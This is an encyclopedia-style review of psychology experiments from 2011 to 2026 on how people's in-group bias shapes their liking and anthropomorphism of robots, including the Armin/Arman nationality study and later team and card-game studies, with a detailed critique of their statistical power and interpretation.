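# Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt on robot group membership and anthropomorphism

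## Social categorization and the robot experiment of 2012

Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt, social psychologists at Bielefeld University in Germany, ran an experiment in which German students judged a humanoid robot from the same set of pictures. Half the students believed that the robot had a German name and came from Germany, and the other half that it had a Turkish name and came from Turkey. The students who thought the robot was German rated it more favourably and attributed more human qualities to it.

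Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, concluded that people sort robots into social groups and judge them by group, much as they do with other people. The article appeared online in November 2011 and in print in the *British Journal of Social Psychology* in December 2012, so later writers date it to either year.

### Group bias and the denial of humanity

Social categorization means sorting people into groups by cues such as name, gender, age or nationality, and judging them accordingly. It saves effort, since nobody can get to know every stranger individually. Psychologists call a group that a person belongs to an in-group, and one that the person doesn't belong to an out-group. In-group bias is the tendency to judge or treat in-group members more favourably than out-group members. Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André (2014), in *Would you like to play with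 me?*, count both favouring insiders and derogating outsiders as in-group bias. The two often occur together, but a person can prefer compatriots without thinking any worse of foreigners.

The best-known explanation is social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed at the University of Bristol in the 1970s. They proposed that people draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to. People also want to think well of themselves, and comparing their own group favorably with another helps them do so. Turner and others later developed a more general theory of how people come to see themselves and others as group members. *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction* (Seaborn, 2025), a primer for researchers who study social machines, treats the two theories as parts of a single "social identity approach".

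Even a trivial group distinction can trigger the bias. In experiments published in 1971, Tajfel and three colleagues split schoolboys into groups on grounds as slight as a supposed preference for one painter over another, then had them divide money between anonymous classmates. The boys gave more to members of their own group. A robot's first name and place of origin might therefore be enough to trigger the same bias.

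Group membership also affects how human other people seem. Schiffhauer (2015) reviews the research on this in *Determinanten von Anthropomorphismus und ihre Bedeutung für Dehumanisierung*, a doctoral dissertation that Eyssel supervised. The psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues studied infrahumanization, their name for a mild, everyday form of dehumanization in which people see an out-group as somewhat less human than their own group. To measure it, they distinguished primary emotions, such as pain, fear, joy and surprise, which people also ascribe to animals, from secondary emotions, such as hope, admiration, shame and guilt, which people think only humans can feel. They found that people credited both groups equally with primary emotions but credited the out-group with fewer secondary ones.

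The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in 2006 that people have two ideas of what it is to be human. "Human uniqueness" covers what separates humans from animals, such as morality, culture and sophisticated thought, so denying it to people likens them to animals. "Human nature" covers what separates humans from machines, such as emotion, warmth and individuality, and denying it to people likens them to machines.

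Both lines of work concern people whom others see as less than human. A robot is not human, but observers may attribute human qualities to it, which psychologists call anthropomorphism. Adam Waytz, Nicholas Epley and colleagues have suggested that anthropomorphism and dehumanization are opposite ends of one scale and that the same factors influence both. If so, whatever makes an out-group seem less human should also make an out-group robot seem less human. Schiffhauer considered it unsettled whether a single process underlies both, and wrote the dissertation largely to find out. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's prediction about robots is plausible without assuming a single process, but it fits most naturally with that assumption.

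### From computers to robots

People had already shown group bias toward machines that looked nothing like them. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University, with several colleagues, ran a series of experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary computers. Participants were polite to computers, for example, and according to Schiffhauer, their answers to later questions indicated that they had done this automatically and unknowingly. Häring and colleagues report that participants also rated a computer more positively when it seemed to belong to their own ethnic group than when it had cues of another.

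Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon ran a similar experiment with teams in 1996. They varied whether participants shared a group label with a computer and whether participants' success depended on the computer. Those who depended on it came to regard it as a teammate, and thought it more similar to themselves and its information better. The shared label alone had no effect. This is a slightly awkward precedent for Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's experiment, which relies wholly on labels, although a nationality carries far more meaning than a team name invented for a study.

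None of this quite amounts to anthropomorphism. Schiffhauer points out that a person can follow norms of politeness with a computer without attributing any human quality to it. The same is true of preferring one computer to another. To show that group membership affects anthropomorphism, researchers would have to ask people directly what they think the machine can feel, want or know.

By the time of the 2012 article, there was also some evidence about robots specifically. In a 2005 study described by Schiffhauer, participants used a robot's place of development and language to guess which tourist sights it would know, as they would with a local person. Eyssel and the designer Frank Hegel found that a robot's hairstyle was enough to evoke gender stereotypes. Participants thought the short-haired, male-looking version was better suited to repairing equipment and the female-looking version to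 housework. In both studies, people used social categories to infer what they did not know about a robot, but neither study tested whether people favour a robot from their own group.

### How the experiment worked

According to *Robot prejudice*, Jarrett's (2012) report for the British Psychological Society, seventy-eight German students volunteered, believing they would help researchers improve a prototype social robot. This cover story gave them a reason to rate a robot in detail and did not mention nationality or prejudice.

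All the students saw the same pictures. The researchers told half of them that the robot was called Armin, a typical German first name, and that its developers were in Germany. They told the other half that it was called Arman, which they presented as a typical Turkish name, and that it came from a Turkish university. In the HRI (human-robot interaction) Podcast's *Robots And Racism* (2019), Eyssel said this was Istanbul University. People of Turkish origin are the largest minority in Germany, so a German student reading about Arman might have thought of a foreign country, or of neighbours and classmates.

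Each student read only one description of the robot, as either German or Turkish, which made the study's purpose harder to guess. PubMed, the medical research database, classes *Social categorization of social robots* as a randomized controlled trial, meaning that chance decided which description each student read. Differences between the two groups of students are therefore unlikely to explain the result, and differences between robots cannot explain it because both groups judged the same one.

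The robot was probably Flobi. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt studied the same effect of group membership on judgements of Flobi in *My robot is more human than yours* (2011), a companion paper for a workshop at a robotics conference in San Francisco. Flobi is a robot head from Bielefeld University, about the size of a human head, with a face that Engadget described as deliberately cartoonish. It can move its eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and blush using lights in its cheeks. Its hair and facial features are interchangeable, which makes it useful for research on social categories. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt did not need to change the robot's appearance for the nationality experiment, because they altered only its description.

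### What the students' ratings showed

The students rated the robot on several measures, and the German robot came out ahead on every one that Jarrett reports.

Mind attribution, one of the two measures of anthropomorphism named in the abstract, is a rating of how far a target can feel, want, plan or be aware. The students thought that Armin had more of a mind than Arman. Kuchenbrandt's later experiment with Häring and André, which cites the 2012 article for this measure, suggests what the questions were like. Its participants rated how capable a robot was of feeling hunger, joy, pain and fear, of hoping, and of being aware of things, on a scale from one to seven. They also rated how likely it was to have a personality, a will of its own or a soul.

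Warmth, or how well-meaning someone seems, was the other measure of anthropomorphism. Warmth and competence are the two main dimensions on which people judge each other. The students rated Armin as warmer.

They also felt psychologically closer to Armin, meaning that they reported feeling more connected and similar to the robot. The 2014 questionnaire included items on whether participants were "on the same wavelength" with the robot and had much in common with it. This is the least surprising of the results, because a German student who has just read that a robot is German and then reports having more in common with it may be doing little more than repeating the description.

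The experiment measured contact intentions, or how much the students wanted contact with the robot, and found them more willing to live with Armin than with Arman. The students only imagined living with the robot and never met it, so the experiment gives no evidence about how people would behave toward a real one.

Finally, the students rated Armin's design as better. The pictures were identical, so the robot's appearance can't explain the difference. Either the students' general liking for Armin influenced how they judged its looks, or they expected better design from Germany and this expectation shaped their judgment.

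Neither the abstract nor Jarrett gives the size of any of these differences, which is a concern because the experiment had only 78 students. With two groups of 39, a standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Experiments this small also tend to overestimate the effects they find. The five results come from the same people answering one questionnaire, so they don't independently confirm each other. A student who liked the robot for any reason could have rated it higher on every measure.

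The students preferred Armin to Arman, but the experiment included no robot without a nationality, so the comparison cannot show whether the German label raised their opinion of the robot or the Turkish label lowered it. Jarrett introduced the study as an example of people derogating outsiders, but the results are equally consistent with students liking the German robot slightly more than usual and judging the Turkish one as they would any robot.

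### Why anthropomorphism mattered more than liking

In their abstract, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt report the more favourable ratings first and then introduce the stronger anthropomorphism with the word "importantly". They had reason to emphasize it, because Nass and colleagues had already found that people prefer a computer from their own group, and the preference for Armin extended that result to robots. The difference in perceived humanity was new, though it paralleled what Leyens and Haslam had described among people. It suggested that the label changed what the students thought the robot was, as well as how much they liked it. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt concluded that small, seemingly superficial changes had biased the students' "mental models" of the robots along with their evaluations. They wrote that this showed "how deeply ingrained heuristic modes of thinking about others seem to be".

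How far the data support this depends on the measure of anthropomorphism. Calling a robot warm is a compliment, and people compliment things they like, so the warmth result may only reflect liking. Mind attribution is harder to explain this way, because saying that a robot can feel hunger or pain is not a compliment. If the 2012 items resembled those of 2014, the students who read about Armin were more willing than the others to ascribe an inner life to the robot, and liking alone does not obviously explain that.

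The parallel with infrahumanization is loose, however. Leyens and colleagues found a difference in secondary emotions but not in primary ones. Because the robot experiment's scale combines fear, joy and pain with hope and awareness into a single score, it cannot show whether the same pattern holds for robots. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that an out-group robot seems less human, but it does not test the more specific claim that Leyens made about people.

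The mind result can also be explained without favouritism. Epley and colleagues argue that people anthropomorphize by using what they know about themselves and other humans, and do so more readily when something seems similar to them. Schiffhauer cites an experiment by Eyssel and colleagues that fits this account, in which women attributed more mind to a robot with a female voice and men to one with a male voice. Armin may have seemed more human to German students because they could more easily imagine being Armin. Group membership would still be the cause on this view, but it would act through similarity rather than through a wish for one's own group to do better than the other.

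### Names for different markets

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt expected robots to enter people's homes sooner or later, and suggested that a company selling one product in several countries might give it "a brand name that signifies in-group membership" in each.

The advice goes beyond the evidence. The researchers changed the robot's name and place of origin together, so the experiment cannot show what either does alone. This matters because a manufacturer can rename a robot for each country more easily than it can change where the robot comes from, and buyers may care more about the origin. Armin and Arman differ by only one letter, so it would be surprising if the name had most of the effect and the Turkish university very little, but testing this would require an experiment that paired each name with each place. The advice also covers several markets, although all the participants came from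 one.

### Prejudice, group membership and German products

Jarrett's main criticism was that the researchers had not measured their participants' prejudice toward Turkish people, which left open whether students with no measurable prejudice would still have preferred the German robot.

The 2012 data cannot show whether only prejudiced students rated the robot Arman lower. If so, they were applying an existing attitude toward Turks to a machine. If unprejudiced students did the same, the effect would look more like the automatic habit that Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt had in mind when they wrote of ingrained ways of thinking. They cite a well-known 1989 article by the psychologist Patricia Devine, who argued that people who reject a stereotype still know it, and that it comes to mind automatically unless they make an effort to set it aside. On Devine's view, a student could sincerely hold nothing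 against Turkish people and still rate Arman lower. Eyssel and Loughnan (2013), in *‘It don’t matter if you’re Black or White’?*, later examined user prejudice directly, using a robot's appearance as the cue.

It is also unclear whether the students were responding to a group or to a product. The abstract describes the German robot, Armin, as one that "ostensibly belonged to their in-group", as indicated by its name and where it was produced. But Germany also has a strong reputation for engineering. Students who expected a better machine from Germany than from Turkey would have rated Armin's design higher even if they had no sense that it belonged to their group. Marketing researchers call this a country-of-origin effect, and *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* later tested a version of it with robots from several countries.

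The reputation of German engineering easily explains the design ratings and fairly easily explains the willingness to live with the robot, since people want a machine that works. It could even explain part of the result for mind attribution, if students assumed that a more advanced robot would be more aware of its surroundings. It is a weaker explanation for psychological closeness, because German engineering is not known for warmth.

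Pride in domestic products is another possible explanation, somewhere between the other two. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt cite research from 1964 on why people overrate what their own group has made. A student who regarded the robot as an object with no nationality might still prefer Armin out of loyalty to its German makers, which would be in-group bias toward the engineers rather than the robot.

All the participants were German, so either group loyalty or the reputation of German products could explain a preference for Armin. Turkish students should prefer Arman if group membership drives the ratings, but Armin if the reputation of German products does.

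## Follow-up studies on prejudice, arbitrary groups and a card game, 2011 to 2014

In 2011, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and two colleagues tested whether people still prefer a robot from their own group when the group was made up for the experiment. Unlike Germany, which has a reputation for engineering, such a group has no reputation, so neither national stereotypes nor expectations about product quality could explain a preference. Eyssel later measured users' prejudice, and Kuchenbrandt had people play cards with two robots.

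### An arbitrary group

In *Minimal group* (2011), Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues reported an experiment with 45 participants and NAO, a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran. A journal article, *When a robot's group membership matters*, followed in 2013. The researchers used the minimal group paradigm, which assigns people to groups arbitrarily so that the groups carry no history or stereotype. In the classic case, Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups, supposedly by which painter they preferred. Other researchers have sorted people by whether they overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen, or by tossing a coin.

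Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) cite a 1992 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, which found that minimal groups reliably produce a moderate preference for the in-group among people. The basis for grouping needs more care when a robot is involved. Grouping by a shared taste in painting, for example, would imply that the robot has tastes, which is close to what a study of anthropomorphism is meant to measure. Assigning groups by chance avoids this problem because it implies nothing about the robot's mind.

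Some participants were in the same group as NAO, and the rest were in the other group. Those who shared a group with NAO rated it more positively and anthropomorphized it more. They were also more willing to interact with robots in general. This last result is the most surprising, since other robots had no connection to the participants' group. Sharing a group with one robot may make robots in general seem less foreign, or being told that NAO was in the other group may have put people off robots. As in the 2012 experiment, comparing only these two conditions can't distinguish between these explanations.

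Someone who partly sees NAO as a person may not want to admit it when rating anthropomorphism on a questionnaire. Implicit measures avoid this problem by inferring what people think from how they perform on a quick task. In one version, participants see a picture of a robot for a tenth of a second, then classify a silhouette as a person or an object. Those who associate the robot with people should recognize human silhouettes faster after seeing it. Kuchenbrandt and colleagues cite research on automatic stereotyping, which relies heavily on tasks of this kind. An in-group effect on such a task would be hard to attribute to politeness or to participants guessing what the researchers wanted, but it would still be difficult to interpret. *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* (2023) describes these methods as at an early stage, with results that do not yet form a coherent picture.

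The minimal group experiment is the best evidence from this period that a shared group can be enough by itself. It doesn't show that a shared group was what mattered in the nationality experiment, where stereotypes were also available and may explain much of the result. A preference for an invented group may also differ in kind, not just in scale, from a preference for one's country. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) still treated this as an open question about people, and designed a cross-cultural study to compare the minimal group effect with bias toward compatriots and relatives.

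### Prejudice and a robot's apparent race

In 2013, Eyssel and Loughnan added the measure of prejudice that Jarrett had found missing, though in another country and with another out-group. They showed each of 61 White Americans a robot that resembled either their own group or an out-group. The participants rated the robot's mind on agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. They also reported their attitudes toward Black people.

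Eyssel and Loughnan predicted that participants as a whole would attribute more mind to the in-group robot, and that this bias would be stronger among more prejudiced participants.

The first prediction failed, as the robots' ratings did not differ significantly overall and the averages favored the out-group robot. Participants' prejudice made no overall difference to the ratings either. But the effect of the robot's apparent race did depend on how prejudiced the participant was, which supported the second prediction.

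These results suggest that participants differed in which robot they favoured, rather than all preferring their own group. If the more prejudiced participants favoured the White-looking robot, the less prejudiced must have favoured the other one by at least about as much to produce these averages. This pattern fits Devine's view fairly well, since an unprejudiced person who tries to set a stereotype aside could easily overcorrect on a questionnaire.

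Other evidence suggests that people become careful when a question about robots touches on race. Scientific American reported in 2026 on research in which participants explained their choice of neutral robot colours as industrial or practical, and did so more as the robots became more humanlike. One of the researchers thought they were avoiding a sensitive choice. People have less time to be careful when they must decide quickly. The magazine also described a 2018 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who adapted a video game in which players have a split second to decide whether to shoot. Players were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones.

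So the missing main effect in 2013 could mean that White Americans had no general bias toward the White-looking robot, or that some of them had one and corrected for it. Either way, it complicates the 2012 result. If the bias depends on prejudice, the average preference for Armin depends on how many prejudiced students were in the sample, and another group of Germans might have shown a weaker preference or none. However, Eyssel and Loughnan changed the country, the out-group and the cue, so their experiment can't show whether the German students' judgments of Armin and Arman varied with their prejudice.

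### A card game with MAIK and MALIK

In all the experiments on nationality and race so far, participants rated the robot. Häring and colleagues wanted to know how people would behave with robots in front of them. They invited Germans to a laboratory at Augsburg University, one at a time, to play cards with two NAOs at a touch-screen table. They analysed data from 38 people aged 21 to 62, leaving out five others who could not correctly remember which robot belonged to which group. They report that including these five made no significant difference.

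One robot had the typically German name MAIK and a German flag sticker, and the other had the typically Arab name MALIK and an Egyptian flag. The experimenter said that German students had programmed MAIK's artificial intelligence and that Egyptian guest students had programmed MALIK's. Egyptian students really were visiting the laboratory at the time, which made the story more believable. Both robots were the same model, so participants had no reason to think that one was better built, though they could have had views about the programmers.

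In each round, one player drew a card with an adjective on it, and the other two each offered a noun to go with it. The first player picked the noun that fitted better, and whoever had offered it scored a point. The game lasted 21 rounds, so each player chose seven times.

Häring and colleagues then gave each participant a partner and a competitor. Participants could enter a lottery for 50 euros if their own points plus their partner's came to more than double the competitor's. For 18 participants, MAIK was the partner and MALIK the competitor. The researchers called this the congruent condition because people would normally expect to side with their own group. The roles were reversed for the other 20, so that a preference for MAIK couldn't simply be a preference for one's partner.

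Neither robot had any artificial intelligence. Both followed a fixed script with the same gestures and similar remarks, and each chose the participant's noun four times out of seven, whatever the participant had offered. Any difference in how people treated the robots therefore had to come from the labels and the roles. A drawback of this design was that the partner treated the participant no better than the competitor did.

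### How people rated the two robots

After the game, participants rated each robot's mind on a scale from one to seven. The average was 2.22 for MAIK and 2.06 for MALIK. Häring and colleagues report a p-value of .05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, which means that a difference this large would appear about one time in twenty if there were no real difference. But the test statistic was 4.04, slightly below the 4.11 needed to reach that cutoff.

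Whether or not the difference is statistically significant, it is tiny, and both averages are close to the bottom of the scale. The questions may partly explain the low scores, since few adults would say that a plastic robot gets hungry or has a soul. Participants hardly thought of MAIK as human and were slightly less firm in denying that it had a mind.

They also rated MAIK as slightly more competent (4.84 against 4.58). The p-value was .08, and the researchers rightly called the result marginal when they reported it, but in the discussion they wrote that participants "indeed perceived" MAIK as more competent.

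The ratings of psychological closeness look different, as the averages below show.

| Role in the game | MAIK (German) | MALIK (Egyptian) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 3.69 | 3.23 |
| Competitor | 2.89 | 2.87 |

Here the robots' groups made no significant overall difference, but the combination of group and condition mattered. Because of how the design crosses the two, this means that people felt closer to whichever robot was their partner.

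Häring and colleagues interpreted the same results less favourably for MALIK. They had started from the contact hypothesis, psychologist Gordon Allport's claim that cooperative contact with members of an out-group improves attitudes toward them. If it applied to robots, people who had MALIK as a partner should have rated it better than people who had it as a competitor. MALIK's role made no detectable difference to its ratings for competence and mind. It scored 3.23 for closeness as a partner and 2.87 as a competitor, but this difference was not significant. MAIK gained more from being a partner, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = .06). The researchers concluded that bias toward robots "appears to be hard to overcome", and that even positive cooperation does not make up for belonging to an out-group.

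The closeness ratings give little support for the idea that partnership helps a German robot more than an Egyptian one. Participants with MAIK as their partner felt 0.82 points closer to it than to their competitor, while those with MALIK as their partner felt 0.34 points closer to it. Testing whether the first gain is reliably larger than the second is arithmetically the same as testing whether participants felt closer to MAIK than to MALIK overall, and the researchers' test of that gave a p-value of .28.

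The game was also a weak form of contact. It lasted 21 rounds, and the partner did no more for the participant than the opponent did. Participants rated partners and competitors similarly for mind and competence, but the study could not test whether playing with MALIK improved anyone's opinion of it, because everyone met both robots and nobody rated them beforehand.

### Seven points to divide

To measure how participants used their own seven choices, Häring and colleagues subtracted the points each person gave MALIK from the points they gave MAIK. Seven points can't be split evenly, so this index is always an odd number. The smallest possible preference for a partner was four points to the competitor's three, which makes the index 1 if the partner was MAIK and -1 if it was MALIK.

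Four points for the partner were also enough for the lottery. The script gave every participant eight points from the robots and each robot three points from the other. Four more points brought the partner to seven, and the competitor had six. The participant and partner together then had 15, more than double the competitor's score. If the partner got only three more points, the pair's total and the competitor's doubled score were both 14, which was not enough.

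The average index was 1.71 when MAIK was the partner and -0.90 when MALIK was. People gave a German partner about 4.4 of their seven points and an Egyptian partner about 4.0.

The researchers tested each average against its minimum. The 1.71 was significantly above 1, with a p-value of .03, while the -0.90 did not differ significantly from -1. They took this as full support for their prediction that people would cooperate more with the in-group robot. But finding one significant result and one non-significant result doesn't show that the two averages differ significantly from each other. Testing that requires comparing 1.71 with 0.90, ignoring the sign. A t-test based on the published averages and standard deviations gives a value of about 1.6 and a p-value of about .12, so the difference is in the predicted direction but could well be chance.

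The published figures also make it possible to estimate how many people did not cooperate. If all 20 people with MALIK as their partner had cooperated even minimally, their average could not have been above -1. Individual scores were odd numbers, and in every combination that produces the reported average and spread, between two and eight of the 20 gave more points to MAIK, their competitor. With MAIK as the partner, at most one of the 17 people in the analysis failed to cooperate. The gap may therefore come more from a few people who did not side with an Egyptian partner than from extra generosity toward a German one. Some of them may have been loyal to MAIK, while others may have just picked the nouns that fitted best, as the rules required.

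Häring and colleagues also suggest that people favoured MAIK so strongly that they risked losing the game to it. They write that an index of 2 means the partner finished ahead of the participant, and that 1.71 is close to this. But an index of 2 is impossible, and under the game's scoring a partner drew level with the participant only at 3 and overtook at 5. The average German partner finished with about 7.4 points to the participant's eight.

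There was stronger evidence that people found the game harder when they had to side with MALIK against MAIK. They rated its difficulty at 2.15 on average on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.28 in the other group. Both groups found it easy, but siding with a foreign robot against one from their own country seems to have taken some extra thought.

### How much these samples can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of participants. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, and the table shows how large the difference would have to be, in standard deviations, for each experiment to reach that level in a two-sided test with a 5 percent cutoff. Where the exact group sizes are not given, the figures are based on a roughly even split.

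| Comparison | People | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Armin and Arman | 39 and 39 | 0.64 |
| NAO in an arbitrary group | 45 in two groups | 0.85 |
| Robots of different apparent race | 61 in two groups | 0.73 |
| Points given to a German or Egyptian partner | 17 and 20 | 0.95 |

These differences are large. At 0.85 standard deviations, the average person in one group scores higher than about 80 percent of the other group. Minimal groups produce a moderate bias among people, which by convention means about 0.5 standard deviations. If the bias toward NAO was the same size, an experiment with 45 people had slightly less than a 40 percent chance of detecting it.

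Kuchenbrandt and colleagues did find the effect for every hypothesis they tested. They may have been lucky, or the effect may be stronger with robots than with people, which would be odd. Their estimate of its size is probably also too high. With 45 people, a difference in the sample has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so if the true difference were 0.5, every significant result would overstate it.

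Low power matters just as much for the null results. Eyssel and Loughnan could easily have missed a moderate preference for the White-looking robot. Their interaction with prejudice is harder to detect than a simple difference, because it compares one difference with another. If they had split their participants into equal halves by prejudice, the effect of the robot's appearance would have needed to differ between the halves by nearly 1.5 standard deviations to give them an 80 percent chance of detecting the interaction. A significant interaction in a sample of 61 therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it. The card game did not show that cooperation helps MALIK, but that result is no more secure.

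Each of the 38 participants in the card game rated the minds of both robots, so the study could detect a smaller difference than if each person had rated only one. This is how Häring and colleagues could come so close to significance with a gap of 0.16 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. That estimate is rough, and meeting real robots may have weakened any effect of the labels. But if the effect of nationality on mind attribution is that small, *Social categorization of social robots*, in which each student rated only one robot, had about a 10 percent chance of detecting it. It would have needed about 700 students in each group, instead of 39, to have an 80 percent chance.

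## Robots as team members in other laboratories, 2017 to 2026

Only one of these early experiments, the card game with MAIK and MALIK, had people do more with a robot than rate it. From 2017, researchers in Australia, the United States and Britain put people in teams with robots. Some recorded where people sat, whose advice they took and whom they were willing to hurt. Group membership strongly affected some of these choices, but had little effect on whose advice people took.

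### Where people sat and whose advice they took

In *The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour* (2017), Deligianis, Stanton and colleagues assigned people to a "robot" group or a "computer" group, then had them play a cooperative game with a NAO robot that involved tracking a moving target by eye. People in the robot group sat closer to NAO, but they were no more likely to accept its suggested answers. Their trust in those answers varied with task difficulty instead.

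The groups may have meant more to participants than the minimal group paradigm allows. Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) write in *The black sheep effect* that the grouping worked by influencing how well suited participants thought they were to working with a robot. Someone who has just heard that they would work well with robots might sit closer to NAO out of confidence, without thinking of it as a member of their group.

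Steain and colleagues used a more natural grouping with 18 first-year psychology students at Western Sydney University. Two identical NAOs helped each student with a computer version of the shell game, in which players track an object hidden under one of three cups as the cups change places. The experimenter said that "Psyc Bot" used an algorithm from psychologists at the students' own university and that "Eng Bot" used one from engineers at the University of Cape Town.

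At the end, 15 of the 18 participants chose Psyc Bot when asked to pick a robot for another task. They also sat closer to it, at an average of 136 centimetres compared with 150 for Eng Bot. The evidence for the seating difference is weaker than it appears from the reported p-value of .028, which comes from a one-sided test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives about .055.

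When a robot disagreed with them, however, students were no more likely to switch to Psyc Bot's answer than to Eng Bot's. They cared much more about whether the robots agreed with each other. They switched 54 percent of the time when both robots gave the same alternative answer, and never when the robots gave two different ones. This makes sense for people trying to get a high score, since favouring the home robot could lose them points when choosing an answer, though not when choosing a seat.

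### The black sheep effect

People sometimes judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect and usually explain it as a way of protecting the group's image. If people also judged a bad robot more harshly when it belonged to their own group, it would suggest that they regard the robot as a real member whose failings reflect on the group. A general fondness for products from their own country would not easily explain such harshness.

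Steain and colleagues looked for the effect in a second experiment, with 72 students. One robot gave the right answer in 90 percent of trials and the other in 70 percent. The researchers also gave each robot a warm or cold posture, but this made no detectable difference. They concluded that students had judged a poorly performing Psyc Bot more harshly than a poorly performing Eng Bot, as shown by where they sat and how they rated the robots' intelligence, trustworthiness and warmth.

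The design does not support this conclusion. Each student met one accurate robot and one inaccurate one, so students who met an inaccurate Psyc Bot also met an accurate Eng Bot. They sat 151 centimetres from Psyc Bot and 134 from Eng Bot, but they may have sat closer to Eng Bot only because it was more accurate. A fair test would compare the inaccurate Psyc Bot with the inaccurate Eng Bot that other students met. The published averages imply that those students sat about 144 centimetres from the inaccurate Eng Bot, so students did sit slightly farther from the inaccurate robot when it was from their own group. But they also sat about 13 centimetres farther from the accurate Psyc Bot than from the accurate Eng Bot. This is not the black sheep effect, because students kept more distance from their own university's robot whether or not it was accurate.

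This result is also the opposite of the first experiment's, in which students sat closer to Psyc Bot. Seating distance therefore looks like an unreliable sign of group loyalty, which weakens the 2017 result too.

Steain and colleagues acknowledge the further difficulty that students never learned which answers were correct, so to them an inaccurate robot was mainly one that often disagreed. The results for trust don't suggest harshness toward the in-group either, because poor accuracy reduced students' trust in Eng Bot's answers but had no significant effect on their trust in Psyc Bot's.

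Students rated Psyc Bot as slightly more humanlike than Eng Bot (3.38 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale, p = .024). But the researchers tested eight such scales, so one result of this strength could easily be due to chance.

### Loud noise for human opponents

The strongest evidence that group membership changes behaviour comes from the United States. In *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020), 81 students at New Mexico State University competed in teams of two people and two robots. For 45 of them, the robots were NAOs that greeted them in English. The other 36 had iRobot Creates, wheeled discs with the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which only beeped. All the players, including the robots, wore red or blue armbands.

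The teams guessed the prices of household items. After each round, a member of the winning team assigned each of the eight players a blast of noise between 80 and 135 decibels, in steps of five. No two players could receive the same volume, so the member had to give someone at least 115 decibels. The experimenter said that the robots heard much as people do and found the noise about as unpleasant. In fact, a computer simulated the other players' choices, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

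Participants gave softer noise to teammates than to opponents, and softer noise to people than to robots. Team membership accounted for 59 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 18 percent for the difference between people and robots. As a result, participants gave softer noise to robots on their own team, even the beeping discs, than to people on the other team.

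The questionnaires give a more mixed picture. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, with mind again divided into agency and experience.

| Player | Liking | Feeling like a group | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammate | 6.20 | 5.41 | 5.72 | 5.66 |
| Robot teammate | 5.64 | 4.49 | 4.22 | 3.67 |
| Human opponent | 5.57 | 3.73 | 5.54 | 5.46 |
| Robot opponent | 5.32 | 3.59 | 4.36 | 3.92 |

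Participants felt more part of a group with a robot teammate than with a human opponent, but liked the two about equally. They attributed far more mind to the human opponent. Fraune writes that robot teammates scored higher than human opponents on agency and experience, but the robots' averages were lower.

The result most relevant to Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's claim is that participants credited robot teammates with no more mind than robot opponents, and on average slightly less. So people can strongly favour a robot because it is on their side without seeing it as any more human. Participants rated the robots near 4, the point labelled "average human", and the people well above it, so they probably didn't take the label literally. But even a loosely used scale would have picked up a large difference between robot teammates and robot opponents.

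It is also unclear how much harm participants thought they were doing. They rated the pain of every kind of player below the middle of the scale, and the robots' pain about as high as the people's. They may therefore have believed they were sparing one player mild discomfort by giving it to another, rather than hurting a person to spare a robot.

Tactics could also explain some of the behaviour. Each team's answer was supposedly the average of its members' guesses, so a player who wanted to win had a reason to distract opponents and spare teammates, human or robot. Participants gave softer noise to robot teammates they considered more useful (a correlation of -.33), but also to those they felt more of a group with (-.26), so tactics probably don't explain all of it.

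### Empathy and pleasure at others' misfortune

In Britain, de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, asked whether people's feelings also depend on team membership. They ran four online experiments with 361 people, about 300 of whom remained after exclusions. In the first two experiments, all the players were human, or participants believed they were. The third added Cozmo, a small toy robot with a mechanical look, and the fourth used NAO. The analysis of these two robot experiments included 180 people.

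Participants pressed a key as soon as a square on the screen turned white, and the pair with the faster average time won the round. In the robot experiments, each participant played with one human and two robots, and changed partners every ten rounds until they had teamed up with all three. Each robot was thus a teammate in some rounds and an opponent in others, so any preference had to come from the teams rather than from the robot itself. Participants saw the robots only in a short video and as players on a screen.

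After each round, participants rated how good and how bad each player's result made them feel, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers counted feeling good about a win or bad about a loss as empathy, and feeling good about a loss as schadenfreude. Participants showed more empathy for teammates and more schadenfreude toward opponents. Whether the player was a human or a robot made little difference. In the NAO experiment, participants felt 0.42 points better about an opponent's loss than about their own, for both human and robot opponents.

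These ratings may reflect how participants felt about the result of the round rather than about the other players. One team's win was always the other's loss, and the researchers offered a £20 bonus to the fastest tenth of teams, so anyone pleased to have won would also be pleased that the opponents had lost. The averages from the all-human game fit this reading. After a win, participants rated their good feeling at 0.74 for their teammate and 0.68 for the defeated opponents. After a loss, the figures were 0.36 for the teammate and 0.30 for the victorious opponents. People seem to have rated everyone in the round much the same, depending on whether they had won. If so, that would explain why robots and humans got the same ratings, since a win was worth the same against either.

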